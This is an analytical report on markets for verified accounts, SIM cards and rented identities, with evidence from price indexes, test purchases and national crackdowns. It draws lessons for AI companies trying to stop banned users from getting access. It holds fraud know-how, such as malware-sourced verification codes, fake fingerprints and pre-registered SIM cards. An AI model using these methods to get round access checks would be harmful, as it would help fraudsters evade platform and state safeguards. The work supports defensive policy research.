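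The cost of the SIM card explains less of the Japanese price than the team suggests. One card can receive codes for hundreds of platforms. Dek describes sellers recovering the cost of a card by selling codes in high demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and then profiting from the rest. At the average Japanese price, just 20 codes from one card would bring in almost $100. Unless sellers sell very few codes per card, which is possible, most of the Japanese price must be due to something else. The most likely reason is that sellers have trouble getting enough Japanese numbers.

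Within one country, the price of verifying an account differs widely between platforms. SIM prices and ID rules cannot explain this, because the cards, the shops and the law are the same. The Jerusalem Post found that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. In Malaysia, a code cost $1.42 for WhatsApp and one cent for the chat service Discord. Roozenbeek suggested that messaging apps vet new accounts more strictly, and called X "quite lax". WhatsApp says that it screens users by technical and behavioural signals as well as by phone number. Demand could explain some of the gap, but these comparisons suggest that a platform has a good deal of control over the price of its own accounts, whatever the SIM law.

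Some sellers don't need to buy SIM cards. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws* investigated a service that obtained its verification codes through malware on other people's phones. The owner may have shown a passport when buying the SIM card, and has no idea that a stranger is using the number. A stricter ID rule at the shop would not affect this supply.

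### Prices before elections

Elections provide the clearest sign that demand affects these prices. The Cambridge team looked at eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, and the team found no link with elections on the other six.

Its explanation is that WhatsApp and Telegram reveal a user's phone number, so anyone posing as a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, someone can post about an American election from a Russian account without most readers knowing. This explanation fits the pattern well and implies that a service can push evaders towards more expensive numbers by revealing or enforcing the country of registration, although many of the sellers also offer ways around country labels.

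The buyers behind the rise could plausibly have been influence operations, ordinary campaign marketers or swindlers exploiting the news. Dek thinks state operations often use their own closed infrastructure. If so, the most capable operations would not show up in the index. The rise is also small in absolute terms, since 15 per cent of WhatsApp's average price is about 15 cents.

The same difficulty applies to the index as a whole. Malaysiakini reports more than 1.7 million codes on offer for Malaysia alone, but this counts what sellers claim to have, not accounts that anyone created. One of the sellers told The Jerusalem Post that testers, marketers and people worried about their personal data use its service. Roozenbeek accepts that legitimate uses exist, but says the companies don't exist for that purpose. He is probably right, but price data can't distinguish legitimate buyers from fraudulent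 ones, because a privacy-minded teenager and a fraudster pay the same 8 cents.

This matters more for AI than for social media. Each fake follower does a little harm, so the number of fake accounts roughly indicates the total harm. With dangerous AI capabilities, one buyer in a million might cause nearly all the harm.

### Buying accounts to see whether they work

The Cambridge team also made test purchases. Codes for US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time from one big seller and more than 90% of the time from another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers often carry data that link them to a business provider, and many platforms block them, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

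An evader therefore pays more than the listed price for each working account. If both sellers charged 8 cents, a working account would cost about 38 cents from the first and 9 cents from the second. Some platforms also ban the network address that a failed attempt came from, which adds to the evader's costs.

*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) was a much larger study and did the most to establish test purchases as a method. The team bought 121,027 fake accounts on Twitter, now X, between June 2012 and April 2013. They found 27 merchants through web shops, forums and freelance sites, and ordered from the better ones about every two weeks, usually 1,000 accounts at a time. Twitter approved the purchases and let the team see how each account had been registered and what happened to it afterwards, which price surveys cannot show.

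The median price of a Twitter account was 4 cents. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three, and they rarely raised their prices. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of the accounts that were left dormant after purchase.

Cheating was common but did not stop the trade. Eight merchants tried to sell the team a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. The team deliberately left the passwords unchanged. Somebody logged back in to 10% of the accounts, typically within three days, and merchants resold 6% of them to other customers. A spammer who buys in bulk can tolerate losing one account in ten, but that risk would be more worrying for someone who needs a single account to stay private.

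Herley and Florêncio had argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) that some underground markets were full of such sellers. They compared these markets to what economists call a market for "lemons", where buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Buyers therefore offer only what a doubtful product is worth, which gives honest sellers less reason to stay. A low price in such a market may be a sign of worthless goods rather than a weak check. The Twitter purchases suggest that the worst version of this did not apply to bulk accounts, perhaps because customers could test them quickly and came back for more. Some merchants offered 48 hours of support and honoured at least some requests for replacements.

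Comparing the prices of accounts with and without a check also gives an estimate of how much the check adds. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, against $30 for those without, a rise of 56%. An email address cost well under a cent, so much of the increase presumably came from the work of handling the confirmation. Phone verification added far more, with merchants asking about 10 cents for a Facebook account without it and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one with it. The team had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so it could not check that the Facebook ones were real.

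At the time, sellers advertised phone verification for 10 to 15 cents in orders of 100,000, and 25 cents in smaller ones. Twelve years later, the Cambridge index's average for Facebook is 8 cents. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the phone check has become harder to evade. Small buyers in the earlier market paid about twice as much per code as bulk buyers, but for someone who needed one account, the difference was only 10 to 15 cents.

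### When the price moves and when it does not

At the end of the study, Twitter tried to shut the market down. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues had noticed that merchants' software left patterns in names, email addresses and the way it filled in the sign-up form. They used these patterns to identify several million other accounts, and Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of the fraudulent accounts that the 27 merchants had registered. The team immediately ordered 14,067 more from the ten merchants with the largest apparent stocks. Ninety per cent were already suspended when they arrived, and one merchant complained that "all of the stock got suspended".

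Two weeks later the team bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54% of them did not work. The merchants had started registering new accounts, and Twitter had not yet changed the sign-up process to stop them.

The team saw no appreciable rise in prices during this period. At the earlier median of 4 cents, a working account would have cost about 40 cents just after the sweep and 9 cents two weeks later, not counting any replacements from the merchant. Anyone tracking only the asking price would have missed this tenfold increase in the real cost and the fall that followed.

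A later study of Google accounts found the opposite, that the price moved when a defence was failing. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked the public prices of 14 merchants and bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them, paying between $85 and $500 per thousand. Every account worked when it arrived, but Google had disabled 68% of them a month later. A buyer would therefore have had to buy about three accounts for each one that lasted a month.

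During the study, the price of these accounts fell by 30 to 40% because merchants had found a supply of nearly free phone numbers. By combining free internet phone services, they could get enough numbers for 25 accounts by solving a single CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated sign-ups. Accounts created this way made up 60 to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. In January, Google blocked the numbers involved, limited other internet-based numbers to one account each, and did the same for some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. The price then returned to its earlier level.

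Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues concluded that a company can use prices as an "early warning of failing defenses". That seems right, but the warning was weak. The price of an account fell by only about a third, although the cost of a phone number had fallen almost to zero, and merchants charging more than $150 per thousand hardly changed their prices. A company with only price data would have known that something was wrong, but not what. Identifying the phone services required the purchased accounts and Google's own records of 300,000 disabled ones.

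Google's success was also partial. In April the team bought 2,478 more accounts. The internet phone company used for 80% of the accounts bought earlier was used for only 12% of these, but merchants had moved to other services, some of which the researchers had not seen before.

The difference between the two cases makes sense if sellers' prices mainly follow their costs. Free phone numbers made Google accounts cheaper to produce, and competing sellers passed some of the saving on to buyers. Twitter's sweep destroyed accounts that were cheap to replace but barely changed the cost of registering new ones. Customers who had already paid bore much of the loss. By this reasoning, an AI company that gets better at banning accounts already in use should not expect asking prices to rise much, even if it makes evasion a lot more expensive.

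Some of the same researchers were later more cautious about prices in general. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues noted that the main sellers of solved CAPTCHAs charged $1 to $2 per thousand, while others charged more than $20 for the same thing. They saw no easy way to distinguish real prices from inflated ones. They also argued that researchers cannot tell how much a price increase would hurt a product's buyers without knowing how long the product lasts.

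Social media accounts illustrate the second problem. Codes for X and TikTok cost almost the same in the Cambridge index, 10 and 11 cents. But in a 2024 test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga that buys fake engagement to see how platforms respond, X removed 50% of the fake accounts the centre identified and TikTok removed 3%. The two studies followed different accounts, so combining their figures would not give a precise cost. They suggest, though, that keeping a fake account running can be much harder on one platform than on another with similarly cheap sign-up checks.

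Prices also depend on what is for sale. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts on offer at 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157, more than a thousand times the price of a code for the same kinds of platform. Asking prices totaled over $64 million, or nearly $1,700 per account, so a minority of accounts must have been very expensive. A code opens an empty account, while these sellers could offer an established profile, perhaps with an audience. On AI platforms, too, an account with a long and ordinary history would probably be worth more than a new one, particularly if the company gives established customers more freedom.

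### Accounts behind a document check

All the prices so far are for checks that an evader can pass without another person's face. Prices for verified accounts at banks and crypto exchanges would be more informative about identity rental, but the evidence on them is much poorer. The cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk investigated the sale of verified exchange accounts in 2021. A dark-web price list from 2023 also included such accounts, but it gives only that year's asking prices.

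CertiK, a blockchain security company, found verified exchange accounts for sale on 4% of 300 dark-web markets, or about 12. An evader needs only one market with a reliable seller, and much of the trade could take place on messaging apps that the count does not cover. The count could equally be too high if some of the 12 had no real accounts to sell.

In 2025 Resistant AI, which sells fraud detection to financial companies, went further and bought a verified bank account. This is better evidence than any advertisement because it proves that such an account can be bought. A single purchase can't establish a failure rate or how long these accounts usually survive, however, and Resistant AI has some commercial interest in publicising a success.

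Even a reliable price would not show whether the account was rented. A seller's "verified account" could come from a paid lender, a thief, a forger or someone deceived by a fake job offer, and the buyer may neither know nor care which. To tell these sources apart, researchers would need access to the company's own records on the accounts they had bought, as Twitter gave Thomas and colleagues. Banks and exchanges have legal reasons to hesitate to grant such access.

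### An experiment on the people who check

In an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients would check who those clients were. They did not try to buy their way past the checks. A shell company has no real business of its own, and if nobody can trace its owner, it is useful for laundering money or hiding bribes. International standards therefore call for these firms to establish who their customers are.

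The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries and randomly varied the sender's apparent identity. Some senders appeared to come from rich countries with little corruption. Others hinted at corruption, such as by mentioning work on government contracts in a country known for it, or at terrorist financing, such as by mentioning work for a charity in a region associated with it. Because of the randomization, differences in the replies were very likely due to the emails rather than the firms.

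In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This surprised many people, though tax havens had been under heavy international pressure to improve.

Firms replied less often to customers who looked riskier, such as senders who seemed to be linked to terrorism. Not replying is a kind of refusal, but firms did not demand certified documents from these senders more often, as the official "risk-based approach" would require. Telling firms about the international standards did not change how many complied, but offering them extra money to ignore the standards sharply reduced requests for certified documents.

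The experiment measured only email replies, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing the sale. The emails are also well over a decade old. But because the experiment was randomised, it provides the strongest evidence in this section about cause and effect, and the result is discouraging for any scheme that relies on intermediaries who earn money from each customer they accept. The parallel is closer for a business that resells AI access than for an AI company checking its own customers, since the AI company has more to lose from a scandal.

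The experiment's results can also be used to estimate how much it helps to approach several firms. If 22% of replies request no identity documents and each firm decides independently, someone who collects ten replies has about a 92% chance of finding at least one firm that requests none.

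## Before-and-after evidence from stricter identity laws

Several states have tightened their identity rules for everyone at once, so researchers can compare crime before and after the change. The comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else changed, but usually police also started other campaigns, criminals found new methods, or victims became more likely to report crimes.

| Rule | Start | Outcome measured | Comparison available | Main rival explanations |
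|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico's first SIM register | 2008–09, repealed 2011 | Legislators' verdict that it had failed | None | Rising drug violence |
| Pakistan's fingerprint checks for SIM cards | 2014–15 | Active, blocked and fake cards | Before and after re-verification | People gave up spare cards |
| Philippine SIM registration | Deadline in July 2023 | Complaints about scams | Before and after the deadline | Fake phone masts, more public attention |
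| China's campaign against card lenders | October 2020 | Fraud cases and prosecutions | Same months a year earlier | Other anti-fraud measures, new rules of proof |
| China's limits on minors' gaming | November 2019 | Heavy play | 11 weeks either side, other countries | Few minors in the data, none identifiable |

### Registering every SIM card

Mexico has tried to register its mobile phone users three times. The first register was meant to combat extortion and kidnapping, but legislators repealed it in 2011 because it "did not fulfill its purpose", according to *Controversy in Mexico around the creation of the National Registry*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. Biometric Update's *Mexico's national biometric register of mobile phone users proposal advances* adds that the database had turned up for sale on the black market. The register may therefore have made identity theft easier.

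The repeal does not prove that the register was useless, however. Mexico's drug war was escalating in those years, so kidnapping and extortion could have risen even if the register helped a little. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, maintains that there is no evidence that mandatory registration reduces crime. Its members have an interest in saying so because they bear much of the cost of registration, but the Mexican experience does not contradict the claim.

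Mexico's Supreme Court struck down the second register, which would have included faces and fingerprints, in 2022, according to Global Network Initiative's *Expanding State Surveillance*. The third began on 9 January 2026 for new lines, and the original deadline for existing lines was 30 June, according to Torres Landa Ruffo and Salinas Morales's *Mobile line registration in Mexico*. Less than a week before the deadline, people had registered fewer than half of the country's 140 million lines. The government then replaced the deadline with cut-off dates running from mid-August to late December, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered*. These staggered dates could eventually produce better evidence than either earlier attempt if the government assigned them by something unrelated to crime, because researchers could then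 compare lines that lost service early with lines that lost it late.

From 2014, shops in Pakistan had to check a buyer's fingerprint online before activating a SIM card. In 2015 the phone companies also re-verified the cards they had already sold, spending nearly $60 million and using more than 80,000 fingerprint devices. According to Biometric Update's *Pakistan's biometric verification of SIMs leads to 16% decline in teledensity*, the companies verified about 114 million connections and disabled about 26 million. (ProPakistani, a Pakistani technology site, gives a similar number of verified cards but 98.3 million blocked ones, which probably counts something different.) Teledensity, the number of phone connections relative to the population, fell by 16%.

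The re-verification clearly took cards out of use, although many were probably spares that their owners didn't bother to verify. Some fakes remained in use or appeared later, with about 700,000 reportedly active by January 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Pakistan turns to fingerprint liveness detection to shut down fraudulent SIM business*. A regulator could reasonably call that a success, since it is less than 1% of the connections verified in 2015, but it is still enough cards to supply many fraudsters.

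Most of the false prints came from dead people, and others came from official documents such as voter cards, sometimes with help from insiders. Fraudsters also used silicone copies of fingerprints. In response, Pakistan's regulator introduced devices that test whether a finger is alive and a system that chooses which finger the buyer must present, according to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *Telecom Industry Starts Issuing SIMs through Multi Finger Biometric Verification System*. The regulator also ordered face scans for the buyer and the seller because officials had concluded that phone company employees were helping to issue illegal SIM cards, according to the Daily Times' *PTA notify facial verification to subscribe SIMs is mandatory now*.

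All of these checks happen when the SIM card is sold. Someone can pass them with their own finger and face, then give the card to a stranger. A count of fake SIM cards would miss this because the registration is genuine. The Pakistani figures also don't measure crime.

Under the Philippines' SIM Registration Act of 2022, anyone who registers with false information faces six months to two years in prison, a fine of up to 300,000 pesos, or both, according to Inquirer's *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams*. Users had until July 2023 to register, and more than 118 million SIM cards were on the register that September. The head of the telecoms regulator told senators at a hearing that complaints from scammed users had dropped briefly after the deadline and then increased sharply. The Star's *Loophole in SIM card law* (2023) describes a video from the same hearing in which a police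 officer activated several cards using an ID with a picture of a grinning monkey.

A trade in pre-registered SIM cards emerged after the law. Under a Philippine Senate bill, shops sell SIM cards deactivated and registration activates them, so a pre-registered card already works in somebody else's name. IMT News' *Gatchalian to DICT, NTC* reports that a senator later showed a budget hearing photographs of such cards openly on sale online. Biometric Update's *Filipino MP urges crackdown on unregistered SIMs as first actionable case discovered* reports that officials also found 28,000 SIM cards at a single offshore gaming company that they suspected of running scams. The justice secretary was at first unsure whether the new law applied.

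Between December 2024 and 20 June 2025, the police anti-cybercrime group arrested 608 people for offences that included selling pre-registered cards, according to The Star's *Watchdog renews push to limit SIM registration in Philippines to fight scams* (2025). The total also covers other cybercrimes, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of lending one's name to a SIM card.

The brief drop in complaints resembles the short-lived effect of Twitter's sweep of fake accounts. But complaints can also rise because a new law makes people think complaining is worthwhile. The Philippines recorded 6.16 million text scams in 2024, according to GMA News' *Gatchalian opposes in-person appearance for SIM registration*. Registration therefore did not end them, but without a count made the same way before the law, we can't tell whether there were fewer. GMA News also mentions an official warning about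 counterfeit cell sites, which send messages straight to nearby phones. A scammer with one has little need for SIM cards, so text scams could increase even as usable cards became scarce.

### China's campaign against card lenders

China already tied SIM cards and bank cards to identity documents when police began a nationwide "card-cutting" campaign on 10 October 2020 against selling, renting out and lending the cards. Because the identity check stayed much the same while the risk to lenders rose steeply, the campaign is the main test of whether punishing lenders works. The Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reported that police in Guangdong province seized more than 6,850 bank cards and 48,880 SIM cards in about a month, and that the authorities barred 2,421 people from mobile payments.

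The usual criminal charge is aiding cybercrime, which carries up to three years in prison. It applies to people who knowingly help someone commit crimes online, for example by handling payments. China's top court and prosecutors widened its use in 2019, as Sixth Tone reported. Prosecutors charged 137 people in 2018 and 130,000 in 2022 with trading phone and bank cards and moving money, according to China Daily's *Prosecutions for telecoms, online fraudsters skyrocket* (2023).

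Lenders' behaviour alone can't explain a rise of almost a thousandfold in four years. *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪“主观明知”认定规则检视* (谢, 2026) argues that the main cause was a change in the rules for proving what a lender knew. Courts went from requiring strict proof to presuming knowledge from the circumstances. It could be enough that the defendant had supplied a bank card and that fraud money had entered it. The rules have since narrowed again.

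This makes the latest figure hard to interpret. Cases under the aiding charge fell by 61.7% in 2025, according to 程 (2026), a state television report on the prosecutors' annual white papers. Fewer people may have been lending their cards, or prosecutors may have stopped charging people who lent a single card once and did not know what it would be used for.

The most direct evidence that the campaign reduced fraud comes from its first year. In October 2021, China's Ministry of Public Security reported on the State Council's website that there had been fewer telephone and online fraud cases in June, July and August than in the same months of 2020. Police had by then broken up 27,000 gangs involved in SIM or bank card fraud, and the ministry said the campaign had significantly raised the cost of committing fraud.

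Comparing the same months removes seasonal effects, but the ministry was judging its own work, and the campaign covered all of China, which left no region for comparison. Other things also changed. From early 2021, local governments pressed Chinese citizens to come home from the border regions of Myanmar, where many worked in telephone and online scams. Recorded Future (2022), a report by a security company, lists China's ban on cryptocurrency trading and its new money-laundering rules among the reasons criminals found it harder to operate in China. Any of these changes could have reduced fraud even if people remained just as willing to lend their identities.

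Later court figures do not show a lasting fall. *过去五年 全国法院一审审结电诈犯罪案件15.9万余件* (宋 and 曹, 2026) reports that the number of telecom fraud cases Chinese courts decided rose by 48.4% in 2023, 29.4% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. Xinhua's *China prosecutes more telecom fraud suspects in 2024* (2025) reports that China prosecuted 78,000 people in 2024, up 53.9%.

Much of that increase probably came from suspects returned from northern Myanmar. The number of people charged rose 53.9% to 78,000, about 27,000 more than the year before. Cao's *67,000 indicted for telecom fraud* (2025) reports that more than 40,000 suspects had returned from northern Myanmar by November 2024 and that prosecutors had charged about 29,000 of them. Some of those charges date from 2023, but the returns are still large enough to explain most of the growth. Prosecutions could therefore have increased while fraud itself was falling.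 In the first half of 2026, prosecutors charged 32,000 people with telecom and online fraud, less than half the total for 2024, according to China Daily's *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance* (2026).

The campaign may have pushed some fraud abroad, but it can't have caused all of the growth in Myanmar, because many Chinese scammers were already there within months of its start. Fraudsters abroad still need Chinese phone numbers, since people are more likely to answer a call that seems domestic.

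A case from 2026 shows how hard some suppliers now work to find such numbers. Police in Bozhou, in eastern China, arrested a family that supplied SIM cards to a man relaying calls for fraudsters abroad. In more than ten years of recycling second-hand phones, the father had noticed that some still contained a working SIM card. The family began collecting old cards, and police found more than 400,000. Most no longer worked, according to 央广网's *国内号码也可能是境外诈骗 警方查获40多万张手机卡* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio.

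The family probably would not have sorted through 400,000 old SIM cards for the few that still worked if willing lenders had been cheap and plentiful. This is only one case, and the family was already in the phone business, so the cards may have cost it very little. Still, it is about the best sign that the campaign made registered numbers scarce. It also shows a limit of punishing lenders, because the people who sold their old phones did not know they were lending anything.

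As the authorities clamped down on digital payments, some scammers began collecting money through freight delivery apps to avoid detection, according to Caixin Global's *Digital Scammers Find Analog Opportunity Exploiting Delivery Rules* (2025). A drop in rented bank accounts therefore would not necessarily mean fewer victims.

### What Chinese lenders earn and what they risk

If punishment had made lenders much more reluctant, brokers should have had to pay them more. The available evidence, which comes from scattered cases rather than a price series, shows no sign of a lasting increase in these payments.

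Around the start of the campaign, a migrant worker from Baoding gave friends three cards to cancel a debt of 2,500 yuan ($380), or about 830 yuan a card, and was later arrested, according to Caixin Global's *How Illegal Online Gambling Launders $153 Billion From China* (2020). China Daily reported that two telecom insiders in Guangzhou registered extra SIM cards in their customers' names and sold them for 1,500 yuan each. Six years later, brokers were offering people a little over 100 yuan to open a SIM card. In Xinjiang, a money-laundering gang paid casual labourers 150 to 180 yuan a day to register accounts, provide their bank card details and pass face checks for payment accounts, according to 公安部网安局's *操控实名账户跑分洗钱 公安网安部门成功打掉一个网络黑灰产团伙* (2026), a notice from China's cyber police.

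These figures aren't really comparable, so they don't show that lending has become cheaper. The 1,500 yuan is what a buyer paid for a SIM card, while the 100 yuan is what a broker pays the person whose name goes on it. The difference covers the broker's costs and profit, which may well have increased. In Bozhou, the suppliers left SIM cards in cigarette packets at an agreed spot so that they never had to meet the buyer.

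For *谁在制造“黑卡”* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 潇湘晨报 investigated the SIM card trade undercover in September 2026. In Guiyang, a broker waiting outside a phone company's shop took new cards straight from the people who had opened them, and claimed that several hundred came every day. Phone company staff also took part. At one site, the company's control over its employees failed in the same way as its control over customers, because a colleague elsewhere passed the staff face check by video call for somebody who had no authority to open SIM cards.

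In Changsha, forms on the table warned people that if they cancelled or replaced their SIM cards early, they would go on a blacklist that the four phone companies supposedly share. This threat could deter lenders from taking their accounts back even if no such blacklist exists.

Chinese law forbids people to rent out or lend phone cards, bank accounts or internet accounts, or to help someone else pass a real-name check. Even someone who earned almost nothing from it can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, and serious cases can bring up to 15 days in detention. By the lending condition, a labourer who expected the maximum fine would accept 180 yuan only if they thought the chance of detection was below about 1 in 1,100. But when the reporters in Guiyang called the police, officers took away the brokers and staff and only reprimanded the lenders, so the labourers who accepted 180 yuan may have judged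 the risk quite accurately.

Since December 2024, police have also been able to put people on a sanctions list for two or three years. Banks must then let them withdraw money only at the counter, payment companies must suspend their accounts, and phone companies may not sell them new SIM cards. This is a legal version of all-or-nothing sharing, in which lending one credential puts all the others at risk. A state can impose it because banks and phone companies have to obey. Losing payment accounts is a serious threat in a country where, according to Sixth Tone, the government has had to remind shops that refusing cash is illegal.

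By June 2026, the police had imposed these sanctions on more than 20,000 people, according to 中金在线's *电话卡、银行卡、支付账户别乱借！公安部公布电信网络诈骗典型案例* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 people a month, including fraudsters as well as lenders. The rules mostly target people who lend three or more cards or accounts, lend three or more times, or lend to three or more recipients. Someone who lends one account once can be sanctioned only if the case had a serious impact and the provincial police approve. The sanctions therefore affect bulk suppliers much more than one-time lenders, and a renter with a single purpose would need only a one-time lender.

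Other penalties do reach people who lend once, including some who did not understand what they were doing. Luo Ye, from Sichuan, handed over a bank card in response to a fraudulent job offer and served ten days in detention. Afterwards, all of Luo's accounts were frozen and Luo could not receive a salary, according to Caixin Global's *New Regulations on Telecom Fraud* (2024). The campaign also hurt people who had lent nothing. Hundreds of exporters in the trading city of Yiwu complained that police had frozen their bank cards after gangs disguised illegal money as payments for goods, according to Caixin Global's *Small Businesses Face Frozen Bank Accounts in Crackdown on Telecom Fraud* (2021).

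### Limits on children's gaming

Chinese children have an everyday reason to get past identity checks, and they can often borrow a relative's account. From November 2019, China required game companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to block them between 10 pm and 8 am. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested the rule's effect using anonymised records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China, from about 2.4 billion gamer profiles, in the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after.

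The study defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of profiles played this much before the rule and 0.88% after it, so the odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14. The team had decided in advance to treat only a factor of 2 as meaningful. Many other countries saw similar or larger increases at the same time, so the rule probably did not cause the rise. The team also followed 10,000 individual profiles through the period and found no fall. In September 2021 the government tightened the limit to one hour on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, and heavy play again rose slightly, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

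Even with its enormous sample, the study could hardly have detected a fall in minors' play. The records did not contain players' ages, and Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. The odds of heavy play differed by far more than that between individual weeks before and after the rule, with ratios from 0.61 to 1.68. Minors may have had a larger share before the rule, since Tencent's figure dates from after it took effect, but they would have had to account for about half of all heavy play for the odds to halve when they stopped.

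Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the missing ages and still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. But their data give little reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that the rule worked on a small group. Unity's records also come mainly from small developers, which may have enforced the rule less strictly than Tencent did, and children could have moved from stricter games to theirs.

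The paper calls adults sharing their logins with minors a known loophole. When a minor borrows an account, its hours of play would rise but no new account would appear. New installations fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million, which is consistent with borrowing but equally consistent with no evasion. If borrowing was common, that would be unsurprising, because a parent who faces no penalty and can take the account back at any time has little reason to charge for it.

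### Face checks and mule laws in South-East Asia

Vietnam has moved the identity check from the opening of a bank account to the payment itself. Since July 2024, the State Bank of Vietnam's Decision 2345 has required a face match for transfers of more than 10 million dong (about $400) and for further transfers once the day's total passes 20 million. Someone who rents an account and has only a password and a phone can no longer make a large transfer. Either the account's owner must stay available for the face match, or the renter must spread the money over more accounts. Moving 2 billion dong (a little under $80,000) a day without a face match would take 100 accounts.

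The rule should therefore hinder large money launderers much more than someone who needs to make one small payment. National fraud totals are a poor test of the rule because banks and police were introducing other measures in the same years. Bank records could be a better test. If evaders are adapting, transfers just under 10 million dong should have become more common after July 2024, although honest customers who find the face check annoying would account for some of the increase.

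Thailand has concentrated on punishing people who lend their accounts. Under a 2023 emergency decree on technology crime, someone who lets another person use their bank account for crime faces up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 300,000 baht, or both. Singapore has created offences for handing over a SIM card, or the login details for Singpass, its national digital identity, for criminal use. Lending a Singpass login was already very risky because it gives access to so many public and private services. Singapore's decision to create a separate offence suggests that this risk was not enough to stop people from lending their logins.

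### Which rules changed the trade

Registration alone has the weakest record. People went on selling usable SIM cards in Pakistan, the Philippines and China despite registration, so it doesn't end the supply. We can't conclude that it has no effect on crime, because none of these countries provides a control group. Pakistan's figures suggest that registration can remove many anonymous cards while leaving enough for determined criminals.

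The evidence that penalties on lenders work is better, but not strong. It includes the fall in Chinese fraud cases in 2021, the search through old phones in Bozhou, and sellers' withdrawal of Russian numbers after the law against registering accounts for third parties. Russia's ID rule for SIM cards had not changed, so it can't explain the withdrawal. Penalties therefore probably reduce supply, at least for a while. It is much less clear how long the effect lasts, because brokers in Guiyang could still recruit lenders for about 100 yuan almost six years after China's campaign began.

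Checks at the moment of use have the strongest theoretical case, but there is little measurement of their effect so far. A face check does change what evaders have to do. The Xinjiang gang had to hire people and bring them in to be scanned, though this can be cheap when one scan is enough. Even if the gang had hired a different labourer for each of the roughly 280 payment accounts police found, at the top rate of 180 yuan, it would have paid them about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) in total.

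## Records from platforms that re-check who is present

If the payment companies had repeated their face checks every day, the gang in Xinjiang would have had to keep its labourers available or lose the accounts. Food delivery companies in Britain, the taxi app Uber and a blockchain network called Idena have tried re-checking their users in some form. Idena's records are by far the best because its transactions are public. The British companies and the government have published very little about what their checks achieved.

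### When lending a courier account is legal

Couriers for Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats are generally self-employed, and a substitution clause in their contracts lets them send someone else to do the work. In an April 2024 news release, *Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats to enhance security checks*, Britain's Home Office called substitution "a legitimate part of self-employment". A courier could therefore lend an account to a friend who had the right to work in Britain.

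Until recently, the platforms did not have to check whether a friend standing in for the account holder had the right to work. According to *Illegal working in the gig economy*, a briefing by the law firm Freeths, the duty to check covered only employees, and people without permission to work used the substitution clause openly to get around it. Paying to use an account in this way is identity rental.

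The clause makes detection harder, because a stranger's face on an account does not prove that anyone has broken a rule. An AI company has a similar difficulty with a business account that many employees share.

### The spot checks of April 2023

The best-known figure on this trade is that about two in five delivery riders are working illegally. Grimond (2024), in *It is not clear how many delivery drivers are working illegally*, traced it to a freedom of information request by Reuters. Over six days in April 2023, an enforcement team found that 42% of the riders it stopped were working illegally. The Home Office reported 60 arrests of delivery drivers in a crackdown that month. If those arrests account for the 42%, the team stopped only about 140 riders.

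The small number matters less than how officers chose whom to stop. Freeths' briefing calls these "random checks", but the firm's earlier *Delivery drivers* described the operation as intelligence-led, and TaxiPoint's *Home Office immigration crackdown sees gig-economy drivers arrested* (2023) reported that officers first gathered intelligence to find hotspots. The rate at hotspots can be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose a city has 10,000 riders and 1,000 of them work illegally. If 600 of those 1,000 gather at hotspots along with 830 legal riders, officers who go there will find 42% working illegally, although the citywide rate is 10%.

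The figure isn't a rate of identity rental either. Some of the riders may have opened their own accounts with forged documents. The count would also miss a renter who is allowed to work but can't get an account for another reason, such as a criminal record.

In 2024 the Home Office wrote that only "a small minority" of drivers abused substitution, but it had no better basis for that claim than others had for the figure of two in five. A minister admitted in the Home Office's *Undocumented Workers* (November 2025), a written answer to Parliament, that the department had no estimate of illegal working on delivery apps.

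### From registered substitutes to daily face checks

The platforms tightened their checks in stages. In April 2024 all three agreed to confirm that substitutes had the right to work, and Deliveroo began registering substitutes that month. The agreement was voluntary, and the government was unsure how well the companies were keeping it. In December a minister wrote in the Department for Business and Trade's *Delivery Services* (2024) that he had asked the companies how the checks were working in practice.

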